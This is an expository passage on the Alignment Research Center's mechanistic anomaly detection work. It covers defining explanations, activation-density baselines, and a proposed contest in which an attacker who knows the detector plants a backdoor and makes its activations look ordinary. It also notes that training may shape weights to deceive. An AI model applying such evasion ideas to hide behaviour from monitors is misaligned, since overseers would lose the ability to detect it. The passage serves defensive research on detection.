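The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the plan into three problems: defining what counts as an explanation, finding explanations for important behaviours, and checking whether a particular case occurs because of a given explanation. The post describes finding explanations as the main technical risk. In the small network, someone wrote the explanation down in advance, but nobody can do that for a large trained model. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano still gives less than even odds that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour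 in the first place.

The word "mechanistic" has no precise definition either. According to the ARC overview, ARC usually describes it as a rule never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. For example, if a neuron in layer 6 and another in layer 8 are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, the rule forbids assuming that they are correlated in general. By this standard, a density model fitted to sampled activations is not mechanistic, however accurate it is. ARC applies the rule more strictly to the network than to the outside world because training has shaped the weights to look good to people, and may have shaped them to deceive. Nobody has shaped the world's data that way, so ARC accepts samples as evidence about which inputs occur.

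The overview's author cannot explain how MAD would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Some colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly put the problem aside while it studies why models perform well.

Modeling activation density requires none of these definitions. A developer can already fit a Gaussian, choose its false positive rate on trusted data and check each input as it arrives. The Gaussian can detect an unusual mechanism when the mechanism moves the activations in a direction that varies little on trusted data, as b did in the small network. It is a useful baseline because a method meant to detect mechanisms should find some that the Gaussian misses, or raise fewer false alarms on harmless novelty. Johnston and colleagues suggest that current detectors may be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better tests.

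ARC proposed a demanding test for any such method. The defender commits to a detector, and then an attacker who knows the detector plants a backdoor. The defender has the advantage that the detector sees the input that triggers the backdoor, which ARC expects to make detection far easier than finding a backdoor without such an input. A detector that reliably won would be significant evidence that mechanisms can be distinguished. Against a density model, the attacker would try to make the backdoor's activations look common. In the small network, b already achieves this without an attacker.
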